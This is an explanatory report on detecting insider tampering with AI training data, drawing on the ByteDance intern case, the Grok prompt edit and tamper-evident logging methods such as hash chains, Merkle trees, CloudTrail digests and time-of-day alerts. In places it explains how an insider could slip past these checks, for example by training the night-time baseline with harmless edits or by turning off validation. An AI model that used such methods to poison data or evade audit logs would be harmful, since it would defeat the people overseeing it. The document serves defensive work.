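The login record shows that someone logged in to the machine with Tian's account. If the record is complete, nobody logged in during that period with any account other than his and the owners'. This was a good reason to question Tian, but it doesn't prove that he altered the library.

The login record doesn't show whether anyone edited the library, because it would look the same if someone had logged in only to read code, as Tian said he did. To connect the session with the change, an investigator would want a log of writes to the library's folder. It would also help to know how often team members logged in to each other's machines. If Tian's account had opened sessions on 20 machines that week, this session would be weak evidence. Z Finance describes the login as unauthorised, which would make it more suspicious, but doesn't explain the team's access rules.

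The investigator also has to know when the edit took place to tell which logins are relevant. The colleagues say the script that replaced library files also restored their original dates. An old date doesn't show that a file is unaltered, because a person with enough rights to replace the file can usually change its date too. The team could still have narrowed down the period from when the machine began to malfunction, or from a backup that contained the original library.

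The colleagues also allege that Tian left a hidden channel on the shared storage through which commands could run on training machines. If such a channel existed, someone could have altered the library without logging in to that machine, so the short list of accounts in the login record would not rule out other suspects. The list also included the owners' accounts. The owners had little reason to sabotage their own project, but the log can't show that.

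The scripts are stronger evidence because they concern what someone did, not just where he had been. If a file in the folder had the same hash as the altered library on the machine, the two would be identical. Matching scripts to months of past failures is less reliable, since with many scripts and many unexplained failures, some will probably match by chance. The engineers could test a match by running the script on a clean machine to see whether the same failure appears. A record of who created the files in Tian's folder, and when, would help rule out that someone else put them there.

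Tian admits interfering, but it is still unclear how often he did it, for how long, by what means and to whose work. A log of which account stopped which program would be the obvious way to check his claim that he intervened about five times in ten days. But it wouldn't record changes to a library or to text features, so even a log with exactly five entries would not disprove the colleagues' version.

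### The lawsuit and the appeal

ByteDance sued Tian in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing in November 2024. It demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. It also sought a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses.

The court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays an interview Tian gave to Bloomberg, adds that he lost all his pay from the internship. It isn't clear whether that comes on top of the 500,000 yuan. Tian said on the podcast that the 500,000 yuan equalled his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs, and he called it fair. ByteDance appealed. 字母榜 reported that on 16 October 2026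 the appeal was still pending and the first judgment had not been published.

The award is about 6% of what ByteDance asked for, but its size doesn't show how much of ByteDance's account the court accepted. The court could have found a breach of contract based on the conduct Tian admits, without deciding who damaged LlamaGen's features. The award may also be low because ByteDance failed to prove its losses. Until the judgment is public, neither side can fairly cite it as proof of its version of events.

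Another Beijing case from 2024 led to criminal charges. According to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), an engineer named Wang used his old password to enter a server cluster that his department had been told to stop using, then ordered the deletion of another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours and destroyed 89 terabytes of training material and models before maintenance staff stopped it. Wang said he thought the data was no longer needed. But investigators found messages in which he agreed to run an acquaintance's models on the company's machines, and they concluded that he wanted the storage space. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

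A log of the deletions could show what Wang destroyed, but only the messages showed why he did it. Staff noticed the deletions within a day, whereas the damage that the colleagues allege at ByteDance went unexplained for months. Programs stop when their files are missing, but they keep running when the files are in the right format and only the contents are wrong.

### Which record could have raised an alert in March

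The rest of this section is analysis and assumes the colleagues are right about LlamaGen. No published investigation has tested these checks on ByteDance's systems. Unlike the earlier event table, this table gives a baseline for each record.

| Record | Baseline | Would it have raised an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the language model's weights | Hash of the published file | Yes, if someone altered the weights |
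| Writes to the feature cache | No writes once the features are complete | Yes, if someone overwrote finished features |
| Features of a sample of descriptions | The same features computed from a fresh download | Yes, in either version of the story |
| Account that wrote the features | Accounts that usually write them | Probably not |
| Average and size of the features | Earlier values | No |

The account check would probably not have detected this tampering. According to 虎嗅, LlamaGen used text features that Tian supplied, so a write by his account would have been routine.

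An alert on overwrites would have worked only if the features were sound when first saved. If the language model's weights were already damaged, the cache would have contained bad features from the start, with no overwrite to detect.

Comparing hashes takes little compute, and the baseline comes from outside the company, where an insider can't easily change it. False positives occur because teams often convert weights to a more compact format, which changes the hash but barely affects the model's behavior. The team can avoid these false positives by downloading the original, checking its hash, converting it and recording the hash of the result.

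Recomputing a sample covers both versions of the allegation. An engineer could pick 100 descriptions at random, compute their features from a fresh download and compare them with the cache. Rounding causes small differences, so the alert might apply only when the cosine similarity falls below, say, 0.99. If all the features were damaged, as the total failure of training suggests, a single description would have been enough. If only 1% were damaged, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of

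1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The colleagues' evidence for March includes what they describe as a change that Tian saved in ByteDance's internal code repository, containing the function that damaged the features. If it is authentic, the most direct record of the tampering, with his name, the date and the method, was in the repository for months before anyone looked. An alert for unusual code changes would probably not have helped, because researchers save experimental code all day and often add noise to data for legitimate reasons. The company could instead have required a second person to approve any code that writes to inputs another project depends on.

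The team had another opportunity to detect the tampering when the fresh download solved LlamaGen's problem. If someone had kept the old copy, they could have compared the two files' hashes and found within minutes that the files differed. A damaged disk or an interrupted download can also change a hash, but it typically spoils particular parts of a file or makes it unreadable. Noise spread across the numbers, with their overall size restored, would have suggested that a program had rewritten them. The team could then have checked the log to see who last wrote the file, provided that nobody had altered the log as well.

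The same checks could have helped Tian. If he is right that he interfered with only one intern's programs, and only for about ten days, the hashes from March would match the published weights and the sampled features would be sound. He could then point to records made long before the dispute.

None of these checks covers the altered library that the engineer found in July. It was neither training data nor part of the project's own code, so changes to it aren't among the events in the earlier table. A company that trains models should also record changes to the software installed on its training machines. A nightly program could compare the hashes of the installed files with those of an approved copy, stored where the machines' users can't edit it. Engineers sometimes patch a library for good reasons, and each patch would trigger an alert until someone approved it. But the program would detect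 an altered file whatever its date, and it could have directed the team to that machine the day after the change.

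## Keeping the log itself from being altered

The checks described so far fail if the attacker can rewrite the log. Suppose Ben administers the phishing-detection company's cloud account. On 3 March he deletes 300 training messages that imitate one bank. He also has write access to the bucket that holds the logs, so he removes the entry for the deletion. An investigator who reads the log in April will see nothing wrong with it.

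In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider an insider who has high-level access and can subvert the logging system. They think it is impractical to stop him from destroying or altering records in his custody, so they try to guarantee that someone can detect the tampering. Remedies that expose a change even if the insider reaches the log are stronger than those that only keep him away from it.

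### Separate accounts and write-once storage

The simplest remedy is to send the log to an account that Ben doesn't administer. AWS recommends a separate log archive account with a dedicated bucket, so that different people can control the data and its log. Its guidance *Securing log files* advises letting the staff who run a service read the log but not write to it. Ben can still delete training messages, but not the log entry that records the deletion.

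Whoever runs the log account can still remove entries, and so can an intruder with that person's password. Ben may also be able to stop new entries at the source, because a separate account protects only the entries that reach it.

Write-once storage prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a file until a retention period ends. The NSA's guidance similarly recommends signed, append-only records of data changes. The retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to discover tampering. If the company locks log files for 90 days and discovers the missing messages after 120, someone has had a month to erase the log entry.

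The company also has to trust the storage system. In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach note that the security of "write only" appliances depends on their correct operation. Someone with physical access to the disks may be able to bypass the software that enforces the write-only rule.

### Hash chains

A hash chain lets a reader detect an altered entry without relying on the storage system. The program that writes the log computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

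h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two texts end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The table uses invented, shortened hashes to show what happens if Ben changes entry 2 to "deleted 3 messages".

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 anna.k replaced labels-117 | 5c1e | 5c1e |
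| 2 | 14:20 ben.m deleted 300 messages | a94d | 3b60 |
| 3 | 15:05 collector added 1,200 messages | 07f3 | c815 |
| 4 | 16:40 anna.k published version 58 | e2b8 | 91da |

If Ben leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 3b60 instead of a94d. If he stores 3b60 there, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because the program computed 07f3 from a94d. So he has to replace every hash from entry 2 onwards. That takes a fraction of a second, and the new chain is consistent. But its last hash is 91da, so anyone who wrote down the original last hash, e2b8, can tell that the log has changed.

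The company can therefore detect tampering without a second copy of the log, as long as it keeps the latest hash somewhere Ben can't change it.

However, checking a single entry requires a lot of data, because the auditor needs every link between that entry and the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. That is tolerable for a yearly audit but not if many people want to check individual entries every day.

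### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that an auditor needs only a few of them. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
              /            \
         N1234              N5678
        /     \            /     \
     N12      N34       N56      N78
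     /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
    L1  L2   L3  L4    L5  L6   L7  L8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree with a given root. Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check entry 3. The log's operator sends her the entry and three hashes, L4, N12 and N5678. Following the method that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out, she computes:

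L3 = H(0 || entry 3)
N34 = H(1 || L3 || L4)
N1234 = H(1 || N12 || N34)
root = H(1 || N1234 || N5678)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. If the result equals the root she already has, entry 3 is in the tree exactly as she received it. If Ben had changed one character, L3 would be different, and so would every hash above it. She can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

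Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 80 million entries needs at most 27 hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a complete proof for a log of that size was about 3 kilobytes. The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that speed, the phishing company's 20 million nightly reads would take a little over three hours to log, and its 100,000 monthly changes would take about a minute.

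An inclusion proof doesn't prevent the operator from building a new tree without the entry for Ben's deletion, because all the remaining entries would have valid inclusion proofs under the new root. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes the worry that an operator might enter something in the log today and remove it tomorrow.

A consistency proof rules this out by showing that the later log begins with exactly the same entries as the earlier one. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday, when the auditor noted its root, and has eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was N1234. The operator sends her N5678, and she checks that

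H(1 || N1234 || N5678) = Tuesday's root

If the operator changed entry 2 overnight, the check fails because he built Tuesday's root from a different value of N1234. If Monday's log had six entries, the operator sends a slightly longer proof consisting of N1234, N56 and N78. The auditor combines N1234 with N56 to get Monday's root, and combines all three to get Tuesday's.

Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to show that a search result is complete. Suppose the program marks every deletion and every node above it in the tree, and the hashes cover these marks. When an investigator asks for all deletions, the operator returns them with the hashes of the unmarked branches. To leave out Ben's deletion, the operator would have to present a marked branch as unmarked, and the root hash would no longer match. Ordinary inclusion proofs would not reveal the omission, because they show only that the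 returned entries are in the log.

### Witnesses outside the company

These proofs check the log only against the auditor's copy of the root, so a dishonest operator can show the auditor one tree and an investigator another, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't detect this, so users still have to trust the operator. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a root pass it on to auditors, or that the operator publish it where everyone sees the same value. Either way, at least one auditor has to be honest.

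Certificate Transparency, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an experimental specification, uses Merkle trees to log the certificates that websites present to prove their identity. Site owners can search the public logs for certificates they didn't expect. Anyone who submits a certificate receives a signed timestamp. If the log's operator later can't prove that the log includes that certificate, the timestamp is evidence that something is wrong with the log. Laurie and colleagues say the mechanism could work for any kind of data.

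The phishing company wouldn't want to publish its log, but it could send the root to its accountants every hour without revealing the entries. Ben would then have to persuade the accountants to change their copy as well. If the accountants received a tree's root on 3 March, that also shows that every entry in the tree existed by then. A file's own date is much weaker evidence, because a script can restore the old date after the file is changed, as former colleagues allege happened at ByteDance.

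Ben can still rewrite the entry until the next root goes out. If he makes his deletion at 14:20 and the accountants receive a root at 15:00, he has 40 minutes. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the operator avoids this delay by signing and publishing a new root for every entry.

Somebody also has to run the checks. Crosby and Wallach stress that if an operator knows nobody will ever audit a root, he can tamper freely with the entries it covers. Auditing a random sample can still catch someone who tampers often. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of roots and detects a false one only if she happens to pick it. If the operator falsifies 50 roots, she will catch at least one with a probability of

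1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If he falsifies only one, her chance is 5%.

### How CloudTrail log validation works

When a customer turns on log file validation in CloudTrail, AWS delivers a signed digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest lists the log files delivered in that hour, gives their hashes and includes the signature of the previous digest, which links the digests in a chain.

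AWS signs each digest with its own private key, and customers can download the matching public key to check the signature. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* specifies the text that it signs, which joins four items:

end time || storage path || hash of the digest || previous digest's signature

If Ben deletes the log file that records his deletion of the 300 messages, the digest for that hour still lists the file, so the validation command reports the file missing. If he deletes that digest too, the next digest still contains the deleted digest's location and signature, and the command reports which period it can't validate. He would need AWS's private key to forge a digest that leaves out the file.

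The command starts with the most recent digest in the period. It checks that the digest is in its original location, verifies the signature and compares the hash of every log file on the list. Then it does the same for the previous digest.

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* points out that turning validation on doesn't check anything. The feature is on by default for new logs that customers set up in the AWS web console, but somebody still has to run the validation command. AWS also delivers the digests to the same bucket as the log files, in a separate folder. Unless the company restricts deletion, Ben could delete both, and the investigator would learn that records are missing but not what they contained. AWS suggests requiring a second login factor for deletions. Keeping the logs in a separate account would also help.

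Someone who reads only the last line of the validation results could miss a problem. In a sample from AWS, one of 23 digests has an invalid signature, yet the last line shows 63 of 63 log files as valid. That total apparently leaves out the files listed in the bad digest, because the command can't validate them.

The command also ignores any log file that isn't listed in a digest. If Ben put a fake log file in the bucket to incriminate Anna, the command wouldn't report an error. To find out whether CloudTrail delivered a file, the investigator has to ask for the full output and look for the file there.

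Ben might stop logging before he acts. AWS then delivers a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the command that stopped logging. An investigator could see that Ben's account stopped logging, but not what the account did next.

If Ben turns off only the validation, CloudTrail keeps writing log files but stops producing digests for them. In AWS's example, a customer turns validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January. No digest covers the log files from those eight days, so Ben could edit them without the command detecting it. When validation resumes, the new chain starts with a digest whose fields for the previous digest are empty. When the company sees such a digest, it should find out who changed the settings.

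CloudTrail's validation is well suited to catching someone like Ben, because he doesn't have AWS's signing key. It offers little protection against AWS, which writes the log, signs the digests and supplies the public keys. A customer worried about this could send copies of the digests to an outside witness, who could at least detect later changes. The witness would also need the newest digest's signature, because AWS stores it in the file's metadata, not in the file.

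### Signing datasets and models

Developers can also sign the data and the model. The signer uses a private key to sign a file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signature was made with the private key.

Model signing is further along than dataset signing. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project for signing models of any format and size. OpenSSF explains that without signatures, people who download a model from a public site such as Hugging Face cannot tell whether it matches what its developers intended to train. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) mentions poisoned datasets among the growing risks to AI systems. But Google (2025) described dataset signatures as a future extension, as did *Taming the Wild West of ML*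 from Sigstore, the open-source project whose signing tools OpenSSF uses.

*From Model to Trust* (2025), a SciPy conference talk in July, presented a version that covers datasets. The software was still labeled "alpha" that autumn, in the release *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

Signing only the model wouldn't expose Ben's deletion. He removed the messages before training, so the company would sign a filter already trained on the altered data.

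*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes a system called VAMP, which gives each dataset, piece of software and model a signed manifest. The manifest contains the item's hashes and can point to the manifests of the items it came from. Before training, the developer verifies the signatures and recomputes the hashes of the data, labels and software. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model that points back to those inputs.

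The hashes can cover batches of, say, 64 examples, so a training job can check each batch as it reads it. This would detect an edited copy in the training cache, provided the manifest was made from the original data. But the developer needs another set of hashes for every batch size they want to try. Because a signer can set their own clock to any date, VAMP can also record manifests in a shared ledger that preserves their order.

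The evidence for VAMP is thin. Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft built it as a web service and tested it with the company's ML.NET library. They report no tests against attempted dataset poisoning and don't measure how much the checks slow training. They refer to an earlier paper, on protecting photographs and video, for the ledger's speed.

Hashes detect changed files, but an insider might be able to defeat VAMP's checks. Stokes and colleagues make the strong assumption that the operating systems, the manifest service and the software tools are all secure. If Ben administers the training machines, he could alter the checking program so that it always reports success. To prevent this, the checks would have to run on a machine he doesn't control.

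*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a coalition that develops provenance labels for media, also describes how to use the coalition's signed records for datasets, software and models.

### False entries

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the program added it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could "insert garbage" into their log. If Ben controls the labelling tool's server, he can make it record his own label changes under Anna's name, and the chain will preserve the false entries. The chain could then make things worse for Anna, because investigators may be more likely to believe a log that nobody can alter.

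Signed data can still be harmful. If an outsider submitted 300 fake bank messages before the company signed version 58, the signature covers them too. An insider with permission to sign can also poison the data before signing it.

### Missing entries

A hash chain does not reveal events that were never recorded. If the labelling tool never sends the log entry for an edit, the log program links the previous entry to the next one it receives, and every hash is still correct.

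Sequence numbers can expose the omission. The labelling tool numbers its events before it sends them. If the log contains the tool's events 4,411, 4,412 and 4,414, the auditor knows that event 4,413 is missing. The tool has to assign the numbers itself, because if the log program numbered entries as they arrived, the series would have no gaps even when events were missing.

Sequence numbers don't reveal missing events if those events are the most recent ones. If Ben cuts the connection after event 4,412, the log looks the same as it would if nobody had made any more edits. The company can tell the difference by using heartbeats, which are entries that the tool sends at regular intervals even when there are no edits. If the tool is set to send a heartbeat every five minutes and one doesn't arrive, the security team receives an alert. Each heartbeat should also include the tool's latest sequence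 number. If the heartbeat at 14:25 gives 4,415 but the last edit in the log is number 4,412, three events are missing.

AWS delivers a CloudTrail digest every hour, even when there was no activity, so a missing digest needs an explanation even overnight, when an empty one may be normal.

Gaps in the log often have harmless causes, such as a machine restarting or a network losing messages. AWS warns that a mistake in a bucket's permissions or a service disruption can delay digests, which may then arrive out of order and make the chain temporarily appear broken. The company could wait an hour for late records before treating a gap as suspicious, though this also gives a real attacker another hour.

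Sequence numbers and heartbeats won't reveal a missing log entry if Ben controls the program that produces them. He can drop the entry for an edit before the program numbers it and keep the heartbeats running. To detect the edit, the company needs to compare today's files with a record from a system he doesn't control, such as a list of yesterday's file hashes in the separate log account.

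## Edits outside office hours and the Grok prompt change of May 2025

The time of an edit is weak evidence of tampering on its own, because many honest people work at night and tampering can also happen during the day. Still, once a company has a log it can trust, the standard suggestion is to search it for edits made outside office hours, which are easy to find because every entry has a time. In one well-known case that appears to fit, somebody changed the instructions of the chatbot Grok at about 3:15 in the morning in May 2025.

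### The edit to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. Users noticed, and the problem ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement from xAI that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at "approximately 3:15 AM PST". The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then restored the earlier version, The Decoder reported.

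xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got round it. The company didn't disclose who that was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Nor did it explain how an unauthorised person could have such extensive access to the prompt, or why nobody at xAI noticed at first, as heise online points out.

A prompt is a set of instructions, separate from the training data, that the company places before every conversation. Editing it doesn't change the model, so xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old text. However, a company that discovers poisoned training data has to withdraw every model trained on it and train new ones.

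The effects of a prompt edit also appear much sooner than those of a training data edit. Grok's users noticed them within hours, in effect detecting the edit for xAI. If anna.k changes 40 labels in the phishing filter's training data, the filter won't change until the next training run, and even then customers may not notice. The company therefore needs an alert at the time of the edit more than xAI did.

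Tampering with a prompt and tampering with training data leave similar traces. In both cases, somebody with access changes text that shapes a model's behaviour, and the log records the account and the time. In the Grok case, the missing review was a better clue than the hour, because engineers can have good reasons to edit a prompt at 3:15 a.m., but putting one live without approval breaks the rules at any time of day. A program that compared the live prompt with the last approved version every minute could have raised an alert within a minute of the change.

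### Which 3:15 it was

California was on daylight time in May, so "PST" (Pacific Standard Time) was not the local time there. If xAI meant PST literally, the edit happened at 11:15 UTC, which was 4:15 a.m. in California. If the writer used "PST" loosely to mean California local time, as people often do, it happened at 10:15 UTC.

A one-hour ambiguity in the time of an edit can lead an investigator who compares two logs to the wrong engineer. Suppose one engineer had a session open in the prompt system from 10:05 to 10:40 UTC, and a second engineer had one open from 11:00 to 11:30. An edit at 10:15 UTC falls in the first session, but an edit at 11:15 falls in the second. A log entry that gives the time as 2025-05-14T10:15:00Z, where Z means UTC, avoids the ambiguity.

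Dates can be ambiguous too. Neowin's copy of xAI's post is dated 16 May, but in it xAI says that an incident on 14 May happened "yesterday". xAI probably posted it on the evening of 15 May in California, when it was already 16 May in UTC.

A UTC time shows when the edit happened, but not whether it was night for the person who made it. On either reading of the reported time, it was before dawn in California, 11:15 or 12:15 in London, and the middle of the afternoon in Bangalore. xAI didn't say where the person was. Logs can also omit a person's local time. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) had to leave out the older history of many software projects because the entries lacked a time zone.

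### Whether the remedies held

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to IT-Online.

Outsiders can directly check only the first of these promises. xAI published the prompts, and a public history shows what changed and when. But the published prompt may not be the one the bot is running. Someone who bypassed review again could edit the live prompt without changing the public copy.

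xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder reports that xAI held a former OpenAI employee responsible for the February change. Any changes xAI made after that incident did not prevent the edit in May.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the bot's code, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The company didn't call the update unauthorised, so the episode isn't evidence that anyone had evaded the new checks. But the round-the-clock team was supposed to stop this sort of failure, and 16 hours is a long time for it to continue with staff always on duty.

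### How a time-of-day alert works

The crudest alert flags every edit between, say, 20:00 and 08:00. A better one learns each user's habits. The program counts how many of anna.k's past edits fell in each hour of the day, which gives a histogram with 24 bars. From the counts it estimates the probability that her next edit falls in a given hour:

p(hour | user) = (her past edits in that hour + 1) / (all her past edits + 24)

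The added 1 keeps the probability of a never-used hour slightly above zero, because a person who has never worked at 3:00 may still do so one day. The added 24 makes the probabilities of the 24 hours sum to one. The program then converts the probability into a surprise score:

surprise = −log₂ p(hour | user)

The score is in bits, and each extra bit means that the event was half as likely. Here are some invented figures for Anna, who has made 1,000 edits so far:

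| Hour in Dublin | Past edits | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 11:00 | 150 | 14.7% | 2.8 bits |
| 19:00 to 20:00 | 15 | 1.6% | 6.0 bits |
| 22:00 to 23:00 | 3 | 0.4% | 8.0 bits |
| 03:00 to 04:00 | 0 | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

If the company sets the threshold at more than 8 bits, an edit at 3:00 triggers an alert and one at 22:30 falls just short. The threshold doesn't directly determine the number of false positives. If a colleague of Anna's made 2 of his 1,000 edits in each of ten quiet hours, every edit in those hours would score 8.4 bits, and the program would flag about 2% of his ordinary work.

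The program also needs a history of each person's edits before it can flag unusual hours. After a new employee's first 20 edits, an hour he has never used scores only 5.5 bits, because 20 edits are too few to distinguish a habit from a coincidence. With this formula, no hour can trigger an alert until he has made 233 edits. A company could cover this period by starting him with his team's average pattern.

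Averages of clock times need some care, because the clock runs in a circle. Suppose an annotator makes one edit at 23:30 and another at 00:30. In decimal hours these are 23.5 and 0.5, and their ordinary average is

(23.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 12

which is noon, the time of day furthest from both. A program that took noon as the centre of her working day would flag everything she did. The remedy is to place each time on a circle, with midnight at 0° and noon at 180°, and average the positions. The angle is 360° × hours / 24, so 23:30 is at 352.5° and 00:30 is at 7.5°:

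| Time | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 23:30 | 0.991 | −0.131 |
| 00:30 | 0.991 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.991 | 0 |

The average position is in the direction of 0°, or midnight. Its distance from the centre of the circle, 0.991, is close to 1 because the two times are close together. For 06:00 and 18:00 the distance would be zero, so they would have no meaningful average.

Some programs replace the histogram with a smooth curve on this circle. The usual choice is the von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around the clock:

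p(θ) = exp(κ cos(θ − μ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

Here θ is the angle of the edit in radians and μ is the centre of the person's day. A larger κ gives a narrower curve, and I₀(κ) makes the total probability one. Fitting this curve takes less data than estimating 24 separate bars, but it relies on people working in one block. Claes and colleagues found peaks at about 10:00, 15:00 and 20:00 for the e-mail program Thunderbird, which a single curve would fit badly.

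### How the baseline adapts

Elastic, which sells log-search software, offers models that detect events at unusual times, as described in its *Time functions*. The models compare an event's time with the previous pattern in the data, regardless of which hours a person might consider normal. If a program usually runs between 3:00 and 5:00, they flag a run at 15:00.

One of the functions models the time of day and treats Saturday like Wednesday. The other models the time of the week, which Elastic recommends for people because their habits vary from day to day. It counts the seconds since midnight UTC on Thursday, because Unix time starts on 1 January 1970, a Thursday. If Anna starts work at 9:00 on Mondays in Dublin, her first edit is at 378,000 seconds in winter and 374,400 in summer, when Dublin's clocks are an hour ahead of UTC.

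That hour's difference can trigger a burst of false positives twice a year, because the models need a few days to adapt to each clock change, according to Elastic's *Daylight saving time calendars*. Customers can load a calendar that shifts the baseline on the right date, but they need a separate model for each time zone. Datadog's monitoring software also uses UTC unless the customer changes its settings, according to Datadog's *How to update an anomaly detection monitor to account for local time*.

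A baseline has to adapt, or Anna would trigger alerts for years after moving to the evening shift. But an insider can exploit this. Suppose Ben's past edits look like Anna's in the table, and he makes a harmless correction at 3:00 once a week. Under the formula above, the first four corrections score more than 8 bits and trigger alerts. A reviewer opens each one, finds nothing wrong and closes it. A fifth edit at 3:00 would score only 7.7 bits, so Ben can now delete the bank messages at that hour without triggering an alert.

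The company could slow him down by waiting a month before adding flagged edits to the baseline, but the baseline would then also take longer to reflect genuine shift changes.

### Elastic's rule for unusual logon hours

Elastic supplies a ready-made rule that applies such a model to logons. According to Elastic's *Unusual Hour for a User to Logon*, the rule searches the last half hour of events every 15 minutes for logons at times unusual for the user. An earlier version raised an alert when the model's anomaly score reached 75.

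There are two reasons for the rule. An intruder with a stolen password may live in another time zone and log in when the real user is asleep, and Elastic says unauthorised activity often takes place outside business hours. The first reason is more convincing, because an intruder who doesn't know Anna's habits can't easily imitate them, whereas Ben knows his own habits and can stick to them.

Elastic gives little weight to a single alert, rating the rule as low severity with a risk score of 21 out of 100. Its examples of false positives are people who work late or log in from another time zone while travelling.

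For each alert, the analyst first checks whether the account should be doing this kind of work, then asks its owner whether he knows about it. The analyst also looks for file changes, unusual commands and other alerts about the same user in the past 48 hours, and checks whether the company had approved the work. These steps are better at detecting an intruder with a stolen password than an insider. If someone used Anna's password, she will say that she was in bed, and the company can reset it and look at what the intruder did. If Ben made the edit himself, he will confirm that he was working and perhaps produce a ticket, so the analyst will have to compare the old and new data to learn more.

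The rule also covers only logons, and training data can change without a new logon. Ben could log in at 16:00, leave the session open and delete the messages at 03:00. Someone who uses a storage token like the one Microsoft exposed doesn't log in at all. To catch night edits, the phishing company would have to apply the same kind of model to the labelling tool's events and the storage log.

### When insiders act

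The claim that insiders attack at night has some support in a series of reports, each titled *Insider Threat Study*, by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers found US cases from 1996 to 2002 in press reports, court databases and Secret Service files. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) examined 23 incidents at banks and other financial companies, 15 of which were fraud. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases of sabotage, and Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008) covered 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications.

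| Study | Incidents | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney and colleagues, sabotage | 49 | 42% | 58% |
| Randazzo and colleagues, banking and finance | 23 | 70% | Not stated |
| Kowalski and colleagues, IT and telecoms | 52 | 51% | 49% |

Only the sabotage figure supports a night-time alert, and it is just over half. The margin of error for 49 cases would be about 14 percentage points either way if they were a random sample, which they aren't, because companies often keep such incidents quiet. The studies also overlap. About 31 of the sabotage cases happened in IT and telecoms, so many probably also appear in the 2008 report.

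In the 2005 study, 59% of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organisation, and 56% of the attacks came entirely through remote access. A dismissed administrator who still knows a password can't use his old desk during office hours, and he may have a new job to go to. The obvious precaution against former employees is to close their accounts and change the passwords they knew, which helps whatever the time of day.

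The 2008 report splits its incidents by place as well as time:

| | On the premises | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| In working hours | 35% | 19% |
| At night, at weekends or on holidays | 22% | 29% |

(The figures add up to more than 100% because some incidents belong in several cells.) Of the insiders who used remote access, 88% were former employees. So current staff probably account for most of the workplace incidents, which happened mainly in the daytime.

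An insider who poisons training data may well resemble a bank fraudster more than an angry ex-employee, because he needs the tampering to stay hidden until a model has learned from it. In the banking study, 78% of the insiders were authorised users at the time, and 87% of the cases involved only simple, legitimate commands. In one case, two credit union employees altered credit reports for money over several months. Their job included updating those reports, so removing a bad mark looked like any other update. An annotator who changes "phishing" to "legitimate" on selected messages would be in a similar position. Carnegie Mellon University (2006) slides on the wider collection of cases describe the typical fraudster as a current employee who used his own password, at work, during working hours.

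These cases, including those in the 2008 report, are more than twenty years old. Many more people now work from home and choose their own hours. This makes it easier for an insider to act at night, but night work is also a weaker sign of bad intentions than it was.

### When programmers work

The share of malicious edits made at night is informative only when compared with the share of harmless edits made at night. Claes and colleagues measured the harmless share, or something close to it, by collecting the times of commits (saved sets of code changes) from 86 open-source projects and one Finnish company. For each project they found the eight-hour stretch of the weekday with the most commits, which typically began at about 10:00.

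On average, only 60% of a project's commits fell within those eight hours. The figure ranged from 31% to 91%. If 40% of ordinary work falls outside the busiest hours and 58% of sabotage does, then

58% / 40% = 1.45

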